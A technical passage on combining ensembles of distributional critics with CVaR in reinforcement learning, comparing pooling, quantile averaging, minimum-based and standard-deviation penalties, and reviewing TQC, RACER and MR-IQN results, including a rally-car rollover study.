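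A distribution's CVaR is never above its mean, so neither the average CVaR nor the CVaR of the means can exceed the mean of means. The composite CVaR is the CVaR of the members' CVaRs, so it can't exceed their average. It also can't exceed the CVaR of the means, because replacing each member's CVaR with its mean never lowers the result. Either the average CVaR or the CVaR of the means can be larger, as the table shows.

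Normal distributions make the sizes easier to compare. Suppose there are many members, each predicting a normal return with standard deviation σ, and their means are themselves normally distributed around m with standard deviation τ. Then σ measures the spread within members and τ the disagreement between them. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of a normal distribution is its mean minus 1.755 standard deviations, so the five summaries are m minus 1.755 times the following:

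- 0 for the mean of means
- σ for the average CVaR
- τ for the CVaR of the means
- √(σ² + τ²) for the pooled CVaR
- σ + τ for the composite CVaR

With m = 50, this gives:

| | σ = 10, τ = 2 | σ = 10, τ = 10 | σ = 2, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of means | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Average CVaR | 32.5 | 32.5 | 46.5 |
| CVaR of the means | 46.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Pooled CVaR | 32.1 | 25.2 | 32.1 |
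| Composite CVaR | 28.9 | 14.9 | 28.9 |

The average of the members' CVaRs is close to the CVaR of their pooled distribution when most of the spread is within members. When most of the spread comes from disagreement between members, which is also when an agent has the most reason to be careful, the average overestimates the pooled CVaR by 14 points.

### Pooling and quantile averaging

There is another way to merge several distributions into one. Instead of averaging the members' probabilities at each return, quantile averaging averages their returns at each probability level:

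Q̄(u) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ⁻¹(u)

CVaR is the average of the quantile function from 0 to α, and an average of averages can be taken in either order:

(1/α) ∫₀^α Q̄(u) du = (1/N) Σ (1/α) ∫₀^α Fᵢ⁻¹(u) du = (1/N) Σ CVaR_α(Zᵢ)

The CVaR of the quantile average therefore equals the average CVaR, so it hides the same danger. For the fast line, at each quantile level below 0.5, four returns are 100 and one is 0, so their average is 80. At each level above 0.5, all five returns are 100. The merged distribution is 80 or 100 with equal chance. It no longer includes the crash, and half of its probability is on 80, a return that no critic predicted.

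If one critic predicts a normal distribution with mean −30 and another predicts one with mean 30, both with a standard deviation of 5, the quantile average is a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. Its CVaR at 0.1 is −8.8. The pool keeps both peaks and has a CVaR of −37 at the same level. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains that the quantile average stays normal because, when all members come from one family of distributions that differ only in location and scale, their quantile average also belongs to that family.

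It is easy to choose between the two by accident. Averaging the critics' output vectors gives the pool if the outputs are probabilities on a shared grid of returns, but the quantile average if they are quantiles. To pool quantile critics, the programmer has to put all their quantiles in one list and sort it. Suppose five critics each output ten quantiles for the fast line. The sorted list has 50 entries, five of which are 0, so its lowest tenth averages 0. Averaging the critics' outputs position by position gives ten entries, the lowest of which is 80.

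In *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yoo and Woo (2025) sort all the critics' quantiles together in this way. The result, which they call a quantile mixture, is a pool rather than a quantile average. They measure how far each critic is from the pool and use the largest distance to set how wide a range of alternative return distributions the agent must guard against. They don't use the pool's CVaR as the agent's objective.

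A third procedure looks like pooling but is less cautious than either of the other two. It draws one return from every critic, averages the five draws, repeats this many times and takes the CVaR of the averages. The averages follow the distribution of a weighted sum, so one critic's good draw can offset another's bad one. In the second version of the fast line, every critic predicts a 10% chance of 0. If the draws are independent, the procedure gives a CVaR of about 62, so the agent drives fast even though all five critics have a CVaR of 0. Tselishchev combines the mixture and sum inequalities to show that the risk of a weighted sum never exceeds the risk of a mixture with the same weights.

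Quantile averaging has serious support outside reinforcement learning. Central banks and other forecasters often combine distributions from several models, as *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes. They call averaging the probabilities the linear pool and averaging the quantiles Vincentization. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that both methods give the same mean, but the quantile average is usually sharper because the pool's spread also includes the models' disagreement about the mean. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) reports that the quantile average's variance is never larger than the pool's.

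Forecasters often count the sharpness of quantile averaging as an advantage. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) recounts the argument that pooling several calibrated forecasts gives a distribution that is too wide. Suppose a return is the sum of two independent terms, each +10 or −10 with equal chance, and each of two forecasters observes a different term. Both are calibrated. If the first term is +10 and the second is −10, the return is 0, but one forecaster predicts 0 or 20 and the other predicts −20 or 0. The pool assigns a quarter of its probability to −20, which is impossible because the first term is +10. The quantile average is −10 or 10, which is also wrong but narrower. *Forecast combinations* also cites a 2017 work by Busetti in which quantile averaging did better than pooling when the individual forecasts had large biases.

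This argument applies less to critics in unfamiliar states. The two forecasters disagree because each has information that the other lacks, so combining their forecasts can cancel part of the uncertainty. Critics trained on the same dataset mostly share the same information, and any of them may be miscalibrated where that dataset has few examples. But if the critics disagree only because of a harmless offset in each one's scores, pooling does count noise as risk. The forecasting literature gives conflicting recommendations. *Angular Combining* treats the choice between the two approaches as an empirical question for each application and proposes a family of methods between them.

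### The ensemble CVaR gap

Stachowicz and Levine call the average CVaR minus the pooled CVaR the ensemble CVaR gap. It measures how much pessimism pooling adds, and for the fast line it is 80. Their first theorem is the inequality proved above, that the gap is never negative.

The theorem is correct, but the printed proof establishes a different result. It starts from the optimisation formula for losses, which averages the upper tail, and then writes the mixture as λX + (1 − λ)Y, which is a weighted sum of two random variables. It therefore shows that the upper-tail CVaR of a weighted sum is at most the weighted average of the separate CVaRs. Replacing the upper tail with the lower one reverses the inequality, and so does replacing the sum with a mixture, so the two mistakes cancel. With only one of them, the stated inequality would be false. The two cars that crash independently are a counterexample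 for sums and the lower tail.

Their second theorem limits how large the gap can be. Define the tail of a distribution as its worst fraction α, rescaled to a total probability of 1, so that the tail's mean is the CVaR. The earth mover's distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. For returns, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. The theorem is:

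gap ≤ (1/N) Σ distance(tail of the pool, tail of member i)

Moving probability by some average distance can't change the mean by more than that distance, so member i's CVaR exceeds the pooled CVaR by at most the distance between their tails. Averaging this bound over the members gives the theorem. For the fast line, the pool's tail is entirely at 0. The four confident critics' tails are at 100 and the fifth critic's is at 0, so the average distance from the pool's tail is 80, which equals the gap.

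This is only an upper bound, so a large disagreement doesn't guarantee a large gap. Stachowicz and Levine give a counterexample with α = 0.5. One member predicts D or D/2 with equal chance, and the other predicts D or −D/2. Their CVaRs are D/2 and −D/2, which average to 0. The worst half of the pool consists of D/2 and −D/2 in equal parts, so the pooled CVaR is also 0 and there is no gap. Yet the average distance between the tails is D/2, which can be arbitrarily large. (The paper gives this distance as D, which doesn't affect the argument.) Both members' cumulative distribution functions equal 0.5 between D/2 and D, so the members share a 0.5-quantile and the equality condition holds.

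Pooling is more pessimistic than averaging when the members differ on where the worst fraction of returns begins, but not when they differ only on the returns within that fraction. Suppose five critics for a driving task all predict a clean run worth 20 with probability 0.9 and a crash with probability 0.1. Four value the crash at −50, and the fifth values it at −500. At α = 0.1, the average CVaR and the pooled CVaR are both −140, while the composite CVaR is −500. Pooling therefore gives no extra weight to a lone critic that predicts a much worse crash than the others, although it does give extra weight to one that predicts a more frequent crash.

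Stachowicz and Levine argue that such cases are unusual in practice. They generated a random mixture of three normal distributions, made three ensemble members by randomly varying its parameters, and compared the gap with the average distance between tails. Over many repetitions, the two were very strongly correlated. The test supports their claim that the bound is fairly tight for smooth distributions whose members are random variations on a common base. It didn't use the outputs of trained critics. Critics that assign crashes the same probability but different severity would be closer to the counterexample.

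### When the composite CVaR is not the lowest

The composite CVaR takes the lower tail twice and is often, but not always, the most pessimistic of the five. Suppose α is 0.5, two members predict −4 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, and a third predicts −2 for certain. The worst half of each of the first two distributions is −4 and 0 in equal parts, so all three members have a CVaR of −2. The composite CVaR and the average CVaR are therefore both −2.

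In the pool, −4 has probability 1/6, −2 has probability 1/3 and 0 has probability 1/2. The worst half contains all of the −4s and −2s and none of the zeros, so the pooled CVaR is

(1/6 × −4 + 1/3 × −2) / 0.5 = −2.67

In this example, pooling gives a lower value than any member's own CVaR. The third member's returns of −2 fill most of the pool's tail, so only the worst quarter of the other two distributions fits. The composite CVaR instead uses the worst half of each, which includes some zeros.

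Describing CVaR as an adversary's choice of probabilities explains the difference. With pooling, the adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome from any member by up to 1/α, which is 2 here. With the composite, it may multiply a member's weight by up to 2 and, separately, the probability of an outcome within that member by up to 2. The adversary's best plan against the pool halves the weight of the first two members and raises the probability of −4 within them from 0.25 to 1, a factor of 4 that exceeds the composite's limit of 2 within a member.

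Together, the two limits cap the combined factor on any outcome at 1/α², so the composite CVaR at level α is never below the pooled CVaR at level α². With α = 0.1, that floor is the mean of the pool's worst 1% of outcomes. A developer who switches from pooling to the composite without changing α may get a much more cautious agent than intended.

Eriksson and colleagues compared the composite and average CVaRs with the pooled CVaR on random mixtures of 100 normal distributions. Over 100 runs, the average CVaR always understated the pool's risk, as the inequality implies, and the composite was closer, especially for α of 0.5 or less. This result, which they take as evidence for the composite, depends on the mixtures used. In the normal case above, where every member has the same σ, the composite is closer to the pooled CVaR only if τ is more than 4/3 of σ. When τ is smaller, the composite overstates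 the pool's risk by more than the average CVaR understates it. An agent that needs the pool's CVaR can avoid both errors by merging the distributions and computing the CVaR of the merged distribution.

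## CVaR compared with the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty

Most actor-critic agents use critics that output a single number, not a distribution. A single number has no spread, so the average CVaR becomes the ordinary mean of the critics' N scores. The pooled CVaR, the composite CVaR and the CVaR of the means all become the mean of the worst fraction α of those scores. Before developers tried CVaR, they combined the scores pessimistically by taking the minimum or by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from their mean.

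### The minimum of two critics

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, introduced TD3, an algorithm that *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on. An older remedy for overestimation, double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses each one to score the action that the other prefers. If their errors were independent, the second opinion would be unbiased. In an actor-critic agent they aren't, because both critics learn from the same stored experience and each one's targets contain the other's estimates. For some states the second critic overrates the action even more than the first. TD3 therefore puts the lower score in the target:

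y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

Taking the minimum can underestimate values, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider that far better than overestimating them. The actor moves towards overestimated actions, which spreads their values through later targets, and away from underestimated ones. They also note that the expected minimum falls as the variance of the errors rises, so taking the minimum favours states with low-variance value estimates. For two independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is 0.56σ below the mean.

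The standard deviation of two numbers is half the difference between them, so with two critics, the mean minus one standard deviation is exactly the lower score. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) moves each sampled action slightly in the direction that raises a lower confidence bound. It uses two critics and subtracts one standard deviation in every test, so its bound is the same as TD3's minimum. The CVaR of two scores is the mean minus (1/α − 1) standard deviations when α is at least 0.5, and the minimum when α is smaller. With two critics, the three rules can therefore rank actions differently only if they subtract different multiples of the standard deviation.

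### The minimum over a random subset

The minimum gets more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. For independent standard normal scores, its expected value is −0.56 with two critics, −1.16 with five and −1.54 with ten. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem in an agent that made 20 critic updates per environment step instead of the usual one. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, taking the minimum over more than three critics produced a large negative bias that built up through the targets and made training unstable.

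REDQ trains ten critics but draws two at random for each update and uses the lower of their two scores in the target for all ten. If the critics' errors are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, the expected bias of the target depends on the subset size M and not on the ensemble size N. The bias is never negative at M = 1, never increases with M, and becomes negative for a large enough M if the errors have an upper limit. A developer can therefore set the pessimism with M and use a larger N to reduce noise. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) also describes the subset size as a control that moves the bias from positive to negative.

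REDQ resembles CVaR in that both give more weight to lower scores. Chen and colleagues show that the average of the minimum over all possible subsets is a weighted sum of the sorted scores. With ten critics and subsets of two, the lowest score has weight 9/45, the next 8/45, and so on down to 1/45 for the ninth and 0 for the highest. CVaR at 0.2 gives the two lowest scores a weight of 1/2 each and the rest a weight of 0.

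The REDQ weights are also exactly a weighted average of CVaRs. CVaR at level k/10 gives each of the k lowest scores a weight of 1/k. Multiplying that CVaR by k/45 and summing over k from 1 to 9 gives the i-th lowest score a total weight of (10 − i)/45, as above. The average CVaR level under these weights is 0.63, so REDQ is a mild form of tail averaging.

The random draw itself seems to matter. Chen and colleagues also trained a version that used the weighted sum in place of the random draw. Its bias was similar to REDQ's, but it performed much worse on Ant, worse on one other robot, about the same on a third and slightly better on a fourth. They suggest that the randomness limits early overfitting or helps exploration. A CVaR over all the members also lacks that randomness, so REDQ's success supports using CVaR only indirectly.

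### Subtracting the standard deviation

A lower confidence bound subtracts β standard deviations from the mean. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard-deviation penalty in PBRL, an algorithm for fixed datasets. PBRL computes a separate Bellman target for each critic and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation across critics at the next state and action. The theoretical motivation comes from environments with linear transitions and rewards, where this standard deviation estimates the regression penalty that Jin and colleagues proved valid. For neural networks, the evidence is empirical. On a walking-robot task, the standard deviation was smallest for actions from the dataset, slightly larger after a little added noise, and large for very noisy or random actions.

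In PBRL, the penalty on targets for the dataset's own transitions contributed little. PBRL performed best when this penalty's multiplier was between 0.0001 and 0.01, and the penalty alone didn't control the critics' scores for unfamiliar actions. Bai and colleagues therefore also sampled actions from the current policy and trained each critic towards its own score for them minus a second multiple of the standard deviation. This second multiplier starts large and shrinks during training. Setting the targets for the sampled actions to zero instead was too pessimistic.

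PBRL uses both kinds of pessimism: a standard-deviation penalty and an actor that maximises the minimum of the critics. It averaged 74 on 15 simulated locomotion datasets, while the best existing method in the comparison averaged 68. This result doesn't show how much the penalty and the minimum each contributed.

Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, combine the two in a single formula:

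y = r + γ [min Qᵢ(s′, a′) − λσ]

Here σ is the standard deviation across critics and λ is a penalty weight, written as α in the original but unrelated to the tail fraction. With two critics, the bracket equals the mean minus (1 + λ)σ. The result is below every critic's score whenever the critics disagree.

At λ = 0.2, Soffair and Katz report average gains of 18.5% over TD3 and 18.8% over SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, on six simulated robot tasks. The paper's per-task scores match the TD3 figure to within rounding. But more than half of that gain comes from Ant, where plain TD3 averaged 3,800 with a standard deviation of 4,100 over five seeds, so some of its runs had probably failed. The per-task SAC scores give an average gain of about 11% rather than 18.8%, and at λ = 1 they give a loss of about 6%, where the paper reports a gain of 14%. The scores are also averages of each run's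 best result, which favours methods with erratic training.

The offline results are more consistent. The baseline already keeps the policy close to the data, and the best weight improved on it by 11.8% with data from untrained agents, 4.3% with data from partly trained agents and 6.5% with expert data. The largest weight, λ = 1, worked best with data from untrained agents, where unfamiliar actions are most common. These tests suggest that the minimum of two critics can be too weak, but they don't include CVaR or a penalty subtracted from the mean.

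### When the members are normally distributed

Suppose the members' scores for an action follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. CVaR shifts and scales with the scores, so it is enough to find the CVaR of a standard normal variable X. Let φ be the standard normal density and z its α-quantile. Because the derivative of φ(x) is −xφ(x),

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫ xφ(x) dx from −∞ to z = −φ(z)/α

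The CVaR of the members is therefore m − cσ, with c = φ(z)/α. At α = 0.5, z is 0 and φ(z) is 0.399, so c is 0.80. At α = 0.25, c is 1.27, and at α = 0.1 it is 1.76.

For normal members, the expected minimum is also the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple depends on the number of members. The minimum of two critics is about as pessimistic as CVaR at 0.65, the minimum of five as CVaR at 0.30, and the minimum of ten as CVaR at 0.15. The three rules therefore differ only in strength, and matching their multiples gives the same ranking of actions, apart from sampling noise. If the spread is roughly normal everywhere, switching from a standard-deviation penalty to CVaR has the same effect as changing β.

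### Good and bad surprises

The rules diverge when the spread of scores is lopsided. Suppose five critics score a line through a corner at 10, 10, 10, 10 and 60. The mean and standard deviation are both 20, so the mean minus one standard deviation is 0, which is below every score. If the last score is −40 instead of 60, the mean is 0, the standard deviation is still 20, and the mean minus one standard deviation is −20.

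| Five scores | Mean | Mean minus one deviation | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 60 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, −40 | 0 | −20 | −40 |

A standard-deviation penalty is the same whether the outlying score is high or low. If a slower line scores 5 with all five critics, an agent that subtracts one standard deviation prefers it to the first line in the table, even though every critic scores the first line higher. Raising the first line's fifth score from 60 to 110 raises the mean by 10 but the standard deviation by 20, so the bound drops to −10. This violates the third coherence property, that a return which is never lower should never have a lower measure. When four of the five scores are equal and the fifth is higher, a penalty of half a standard deviation lowers the bound to the four equal scores, and any larger penalty puts it below them.

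CVaR at 0.2 doesn't depend on how high the unusually good score is, but it counts the unusually bad one in full. This isn't always an advantage. If all five critics score another line at −30, CVaR ranks it above the second line in the table, which four critics score at 10. The mean minus one standard deviation reverses this ranking.

High scores can also be worth counting. A 60 among four 10s suggests that the critics are extrapolating, so the true value might be lower than any of the five. If errors are about equally likely in either direction, a large positive error is evidence that large negative errors are possible too. This argument is weaker when the main danger is a crash, because an estimate that is too optimistic about lap time is little evidence of how often the car will roll over.

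### CVaR in small ensembles

With five scores, CVaR equals the minimum for any α up to 0.2, because each score has a fifth of the probability. An agent with α = 0.01 therefore behaves exactly like one with α = 0.2. At α = 0.3, CVaR is two thirds of the lowest score plus one third of the second lowest.

Small ensembles also make the CVaR estimate too optimistic on average. For five independent standard normal scores, the estimate at level 0.1 is the minimum score, which averages −1.16, while the CVaR of the standard normal distribution is −1.76.

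The maximisation formula shows that this error always has the same sign. Let X₁, …, X_N be scores from the same distribution as Z. The CVaR of the sample is

max over a of (1/N) Σ [a − (a − Xᵢ)₊/α]

For any fixed a, the average of this expression over many ensembles is a − E[(a − Z)₊]/α. As with maximisation bias, the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages, so

E[CVaR_α of the sample] ≥ max over a of { a − E[(a − Z)₊]/α } = CVaR_α(Z)

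The proof doesn't require the ensemble members to be independent. If all N are copies of one another, the sample's CVaR is their common score, whose expected value is the mean of Z, so the estimate is no longer pessimistic.

Expected values for independent standard normal members show how each rule changes with the size of the ensemble.

| Rule | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
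| Minimum | −1.16 | −1.54 | −1.87 | −2.51 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | −1.16 | −1.54 | −1.64 | −1.73 |
| Mean minus 1.755 deviations | −1.48 | −1.62 | −1.69 | −1.74 |
| Minimum of a random pair | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.56 |

The minimum keeps falling as members are added, which is the problem that REDQ was designed to avoid. CVaR at a fixed α levels off near −1.76, and for large N the remaining gap is about 2.6/N. REDQ's pair has no such gap, but it is much milder. The standard-deviation rule comes closer to −1.76 than CVaR does in a small ensemble because it estimates the spread from all the members and then extrapolates into the tail. Its advantage relies on the normal shape, since the multiplier 1.755 is only right for that distribution. (It is still too optimistic because a standard deviation calculated with 1/N tends to be too small in small samples.)

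### How far below the members each rule can go

CVaR is an average of some of the members' scores, so it can't be lower than the lowest one. A standard-deviation penalty has no such floor. The adversary's version of CVaR gives the exact point at which the two separate. Since the factors Q average to 1, the gap between the mean and CVaR is the negative of the covariance between Q and Z for the adversary's best choice of Q. It is therefore at most the product of their standard deviations. The variance of Q is E[Q²] − 1, which is at most 1/α − 1 because no factor exceeds 1/α. Hence

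mean − CVaR_α(Z) ≤ √(1/α − 1) × standard deviation of Z

At α = 0.1, CVaR can be at most 3 standard deviations below the mean, whatever the distribution. At α = 1/N, CVaR over N scores is the minimum, so the limit implies that no score can be more than √(N − 1) standard deviations below the mean, which is Samuelson's inequality. With five members, the scores 10, 10, 10, 10 and −40 reach this limit, because −40 is exactly 2 standard deviations below the mean.

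In an ensemble of N critics, no member's value can be more than √(N − 1) standard deviations below the mean, so a penalty above that limit gives a value below every member if they disagree at all. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) used penalties of 4 and 8 standard deviations in MSG, an offline algorithm, with ensembles of 4 and 64 critics. Both penalties exceed the limit of 1.73 for 4 critics, and the penalty of 8 also exceeds the limit of 7.94 for 64. For a normal distribution, a penalty of 4 corresponds to CVaR at a level α of about one in 12,000, and a penalty of 8 to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. CVaR over the values of 64 critics already equals the minimum at α = 1/64, so lowering α to either level doesn't reduce it further.

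Such large penalties make sense if the critics' disagreement is much smaller than their error, so that even the lowest score is too high. But if a rule returns x when every critic scores x, it can only go below the lowest score by sometimes giving an action a lower value because a critic scored it higher. To see why, start with every critic at the lowest score in the ensemble, so that the rule returns that score, then raise the critics one at a time to their actual scores. If raising a critic's score never lowered the result, the result couldn't end up below the lowest score.

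The offline algorithms SAC-N and EDAC keep the minimum but lower it by using more critics or training them to differ more. Distributional critics can also give lower estimates, because a CVaR over their pooled returns can fall as low as the lowest return that any critic predicts, not just the lowest mean.

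## CVaR over an ensemble of critics

An actor-critic algorithm can be pessimistic in the Bellman target that trains the critics, in the score that the policy maximises, or in both. TQC, from 2020, applies a mild CVaR to the target. RACER, the algorithm used on the rally car, applies a much stricter CVaR to the policy's score. MR-IQN, from 2025, uses TQC's target and has the policy maximise a worst case over distributions that need not match any critic's prediction. All three use distributional critics.

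### Dropping the highest predictions from the target

Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, introduced TQC to reduce overestimation in online learning. (Kuznetsov also led the later work on adjusting such corrections automatically.) TQC extends SAC, which gives the policy a bonus for keeping its actions varied. It normally has five critics, and each outputs 25 quantiles of the return, called atoms, which carry equal probability. For each stored transition, the algorithm does the following:

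1. It samples an action a′ from the current policy in the next state s′.
2. It collects the five critics' atoms for s′ and a′, using slowly updated copies of the critics, and sorts all 125 into one list.
3. It drops the ten highest atoms, which is two per critic.
4. It multiplies the other 115 by γ and adds the reward. SAC's bonus also enters here.
5. It trains every critic towards the resulting distribution with the quantile loss.

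Sorting the atoms together pools the critics' distributions, so the average of the lowest 115 of 125 atoms is the CVaR of the pooled distribution at α = 115/125 = 0.92. In general, if each critic has M atoms, dropping the highest d atoms per critic from the pool gives α = 1 − d/M.

The policy, by contrast, maximises the mean of all 125 atoms. The critics have already learned truncated distributions, so truncating again would apply the correction twice.

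The CVaR at level 0.92 is close to the ordinary mean. If the pool is normal, it is only 0.16 standard deviations lower. For the earlier fast line, four critics predict 100 with certainty and the fifth predicts 0 or 100 with equal chance. The pooled CVaR at 0.92 is 89, compared with a mean of 90. The slow line scores only 60, so truncation at this level won't make an agent avoid a danger that only one critic predicts.

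Pooling the critics' atoms before dropping the highest ones removes high outliers better than dropping atoms from each critic separately. Suppose four critics predict 100 with certainty and the fifth predicts 200. All ten dropped atoms then come from the fifth critic, and the average falls from 120 to 113. Dropping two atoms from each critic would leave the average at 120.

Kuznetsov and colleagues measured how many of the dropped atoms came from each of the five critics during training. For a given state and action, the critic that lost the most atoms accounted for about 35% of all those dropped, compared with 20% under an even split. But averaged over many states, the critics' shares were almost equal, so different critics overestimated in different places.

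### How much the truncation contributed

TQC beat SAC, TD3 and TrulyPPO on all five simulated robots in the main comparison. The returns below are averages over ten training runs, in thousands.

| Robot | Atoms dropped per critic | α | TQC | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5 | 0.80 | 3.71 | 3.31 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 1.00 | 18.09 | 15.12 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 0.92 | 7.03 | 5.76 |
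| Ant | 2 | 0.92 | 8.01 | 6.16 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 0.92 | 9.54 | 7.76 |

TQC's gains over SAC range from 12% to 30%, but truncation can't explain all of them. On HalfCheetah, the best setting dropped no atoms, so the 20% gain there didn't come from CVaR. TQC also has more critics than SAC, larger networks and distributional outputs, and it takes about 3.4 times as long per training step. The researchers chose the number of dropped atoms separately for each robot.

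They then tested the components on Humanoid and Walker2d, with four runs per setting. Larger networks alone did little for SAC. Quantile outputs helped on both robots, especially Humanoid. Extra critics also helped, although the benefit levelled off at about three. They tried dropping zero to five atoms per critic, and two or three worked best (α = 0.92 or 0.88). They concluded that some truncation was essential on these robots. The number of atoms made no visible difference above 15, as long as the dropped fraction stayed about the same.

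SAC with a minimum over more critics didn't match these results. Going from the minimum of two critics to the minimum of three is a large step in pessimism, whereas dropping one more atom per critic in TQC changes α by only 0.04.

One of these tests compared pooled CVaR with average CVaR, using two critics and dropping four atoms in total. The first version pooled the atoms and then dropped the highest four. The second dropped the highest two from each critic and then pooled the rest, which makes the target's mean an average CVaR. Pooling first did better on Humanoid, but dropping first seemed better on Walker2d. These results are weak evidence about avoiding crashes, because when α is 0.92 the two orders differ mainly in how they treat high predictions, and both give 89 for the fast line.

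### Maximising the CVaR of the pool

RACER applies pessimism in the policy update, not in the critics' targets. Each critic outputs probabilities on a fixed grid of returns and trains towards its own target, with nothing dropped from it. To update the policy, the algorithm averages the critics' probabilities at each grid point to form the pool, calculates the pool's CVaR at α = 0.1, and adjusts the policy's weights to increase it.

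The calculation of CVaR has to be differentiable for this to work. Stachowicz and Levine compute the cumulative probabilities, cap them at α and divide by α. The differences between successive values are the probabilities of the rescaled tail, and the mean of that tail is the CVaR. Take the earlier lap with returns of −50, 10 and 20 and probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70:

- The cumulative probabilities are 0.05, 0.30 and 1.
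- Capping them at 0.1 gives 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1.
- Dividing by 0.1 gives 0.5, 1 and 1.
- The differences are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the CVaR is −20, as before.

(The printed pseudocode takes differences of the original cumulative probabilities instead of the capped ones. Code that followed it literally would return the ordinary mean, which is 14 here.)

RACER has two further parts that make the car cautious. The first is a limit on the speed command, which starts low and is adjusted during training by gradient steps that raise the same pooled CVaR. The limit rises if the critics' distributions for slightly faster driving have good lower tails.

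The second part is an extra term in the critics' loss that rewards narrow return distributions for actions within the limit and wide ones for actions the policy would take without the limit. A wide distribution has a low CVaR, so this term, like the ensemble, discourages untried speeds, and it does so even when all the critics agree about them.

### Rollovers in simulation and on a real car

Stachowicz and Levine trained each algorithm five times for 250,000 steps on a simulated off-road vehicle and counted how often the vehicle rolled over. The table gives the means and standard deviations on flat ground and on procedurally generated bumps. Speeds are for the final policy, in metres per second.

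| | Failures, flat | Speed, flat | Failures, bumpy | Speed, bumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 ± 35 | 5.87 ± 0.31 | 363 ± 56 | 4.23 ± 0.23 |
| RACER | 69 ± 4 | 6.81 ± 0.64 | 100 ± 9 | 4.59 ± 0.30 |
| RACER without the epistemic part | 122 ± 17 | 6.10 ± 0.41 | 165 ± 29 | 4.60 ± 0.36 |
| RACER without the speed limit | 108 ± 9 | 6.92 ± 0.46 | 152 ± 35 | 4.67 ± 0.13 |

On flat ground, SAC rolled the vehicle about once every 870 steps and RACER about once every 3,600. RACER's final policy was also faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that with fewer failures, the networks use less of their capacity to fit extreme outcomes and learn the ordinary returns sooner.

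A separate safety critic, which predicts the probability of failure and rejects risky actions, reduced the failures on flat ground only to 245. WCSAC, an earlier algorithm that computes CVaR from a normal return distribution, had 253 failures. Its training was also erratic, with an average speed of 2.33 and a standard deviation of 3.03.

The speed limit and CVaR over aleatoric uncertainty account for 165 of the 218 failures that RACER avoids relative to SAC on flat ground. The epistemic part accounts for the other 53, but the ablation that removes it drops both the ensemble and the extra loss term. No ablation keeps the ensemble and averages its members' CVaRs instead of pooling them. The experiments are therefore good evidence for the whole algorithm, but they don't show that pooling causes the gain.

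The trial on a real car was much smaller. The rally car learned to drive a figure-eight course outdoors and was rewarded for its speed towards the next GPS checkpoint. The baseline was FastRLAP, an earlier system based on SAC.

| | Failures | Failures above 2 m/s | Lap time | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastRLAP | 4 | 2 | 5.9 s | 2.92 m/s |
| RACER | 2 | 0 | 5.2 s | 3.32 m/s |

According to the paper's introduction, RACER cut failures by more than half, but the table shows a drop of exactly half, from four to two. This is weak evidence, because if the two systems had the same true failure rate and trained for equally long, six failures would still split 4–2 or more unevenly about 69% of the time. The absence of failures at high speed is consistent with the gradual speed limit, but that comparison also rests on small counts, zero against two.

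### When only one critic predicts the crash

Shortly before the simulated rollover, one critic's distribution had a second peak at a very low return, and the pool's CVaR dropped sharply while its mean stayed high. Stachowicz and Levine present this as a case where the ensemble prevents overconfidence, because a single critic chosen at random would probably have missed the danger.

A low CVaR in this situation doesn't by itself demonstrate an advantage of pooling over averaging. That depends on the probability that the lone critic assigns to the crash. Suppose four of five critics predict a return of 20 for certain, while the fifth predicts −50 with probability p and 20 otherwise. At α = 0.1:

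| p | Mean of means | Average CVaR | Pooled CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19.3 | 13 | 13 |
| 0.10 | 18.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 17.2 | 6 | −8 |
| 0.50 | 13.0 | 6 | −50 |

Up to p = 0.1, all five critics share a 0.1-quantile of 20, so the pooled CVaR equals the average of the critics' CVaRs. Above that, the fifth critic's CVaR can't fall any further, so the average stays at 6, while the pooled CVaR keeps falling as the crash takes up more of the pool's worst tenth. Pooling is therefore more pessimistic than averaging only when one critic assigns a fairly high probability to a crash.

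The example is also a single run, chosen because it ended in a crash, so we can't use it to estimate how often one critic predicts a rollover that never happens. In a second example, the policy recovers from a likely rollover by steering in the direction of the roll, as human off-road drivers do.

### A worst case over nearby distributions

Yoo and Woo designed MR-IQN for offline learning, where every critic's distribution might lack a low-return peak like the one above. In finance, model risk is the harm that a wrong model can do. One way to measure it is to find the worst risk among all distributions close to the model's. MR-IQN applies this idea to return distributions.

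Its critics are implicit quantile networks, which take a level u as an input and output the quantile at that level. They train with pooled targets, as in TQC. To score an action for the policy, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It takes the lowest of the critics' means as μ and the largest of their standard deviations as σ.
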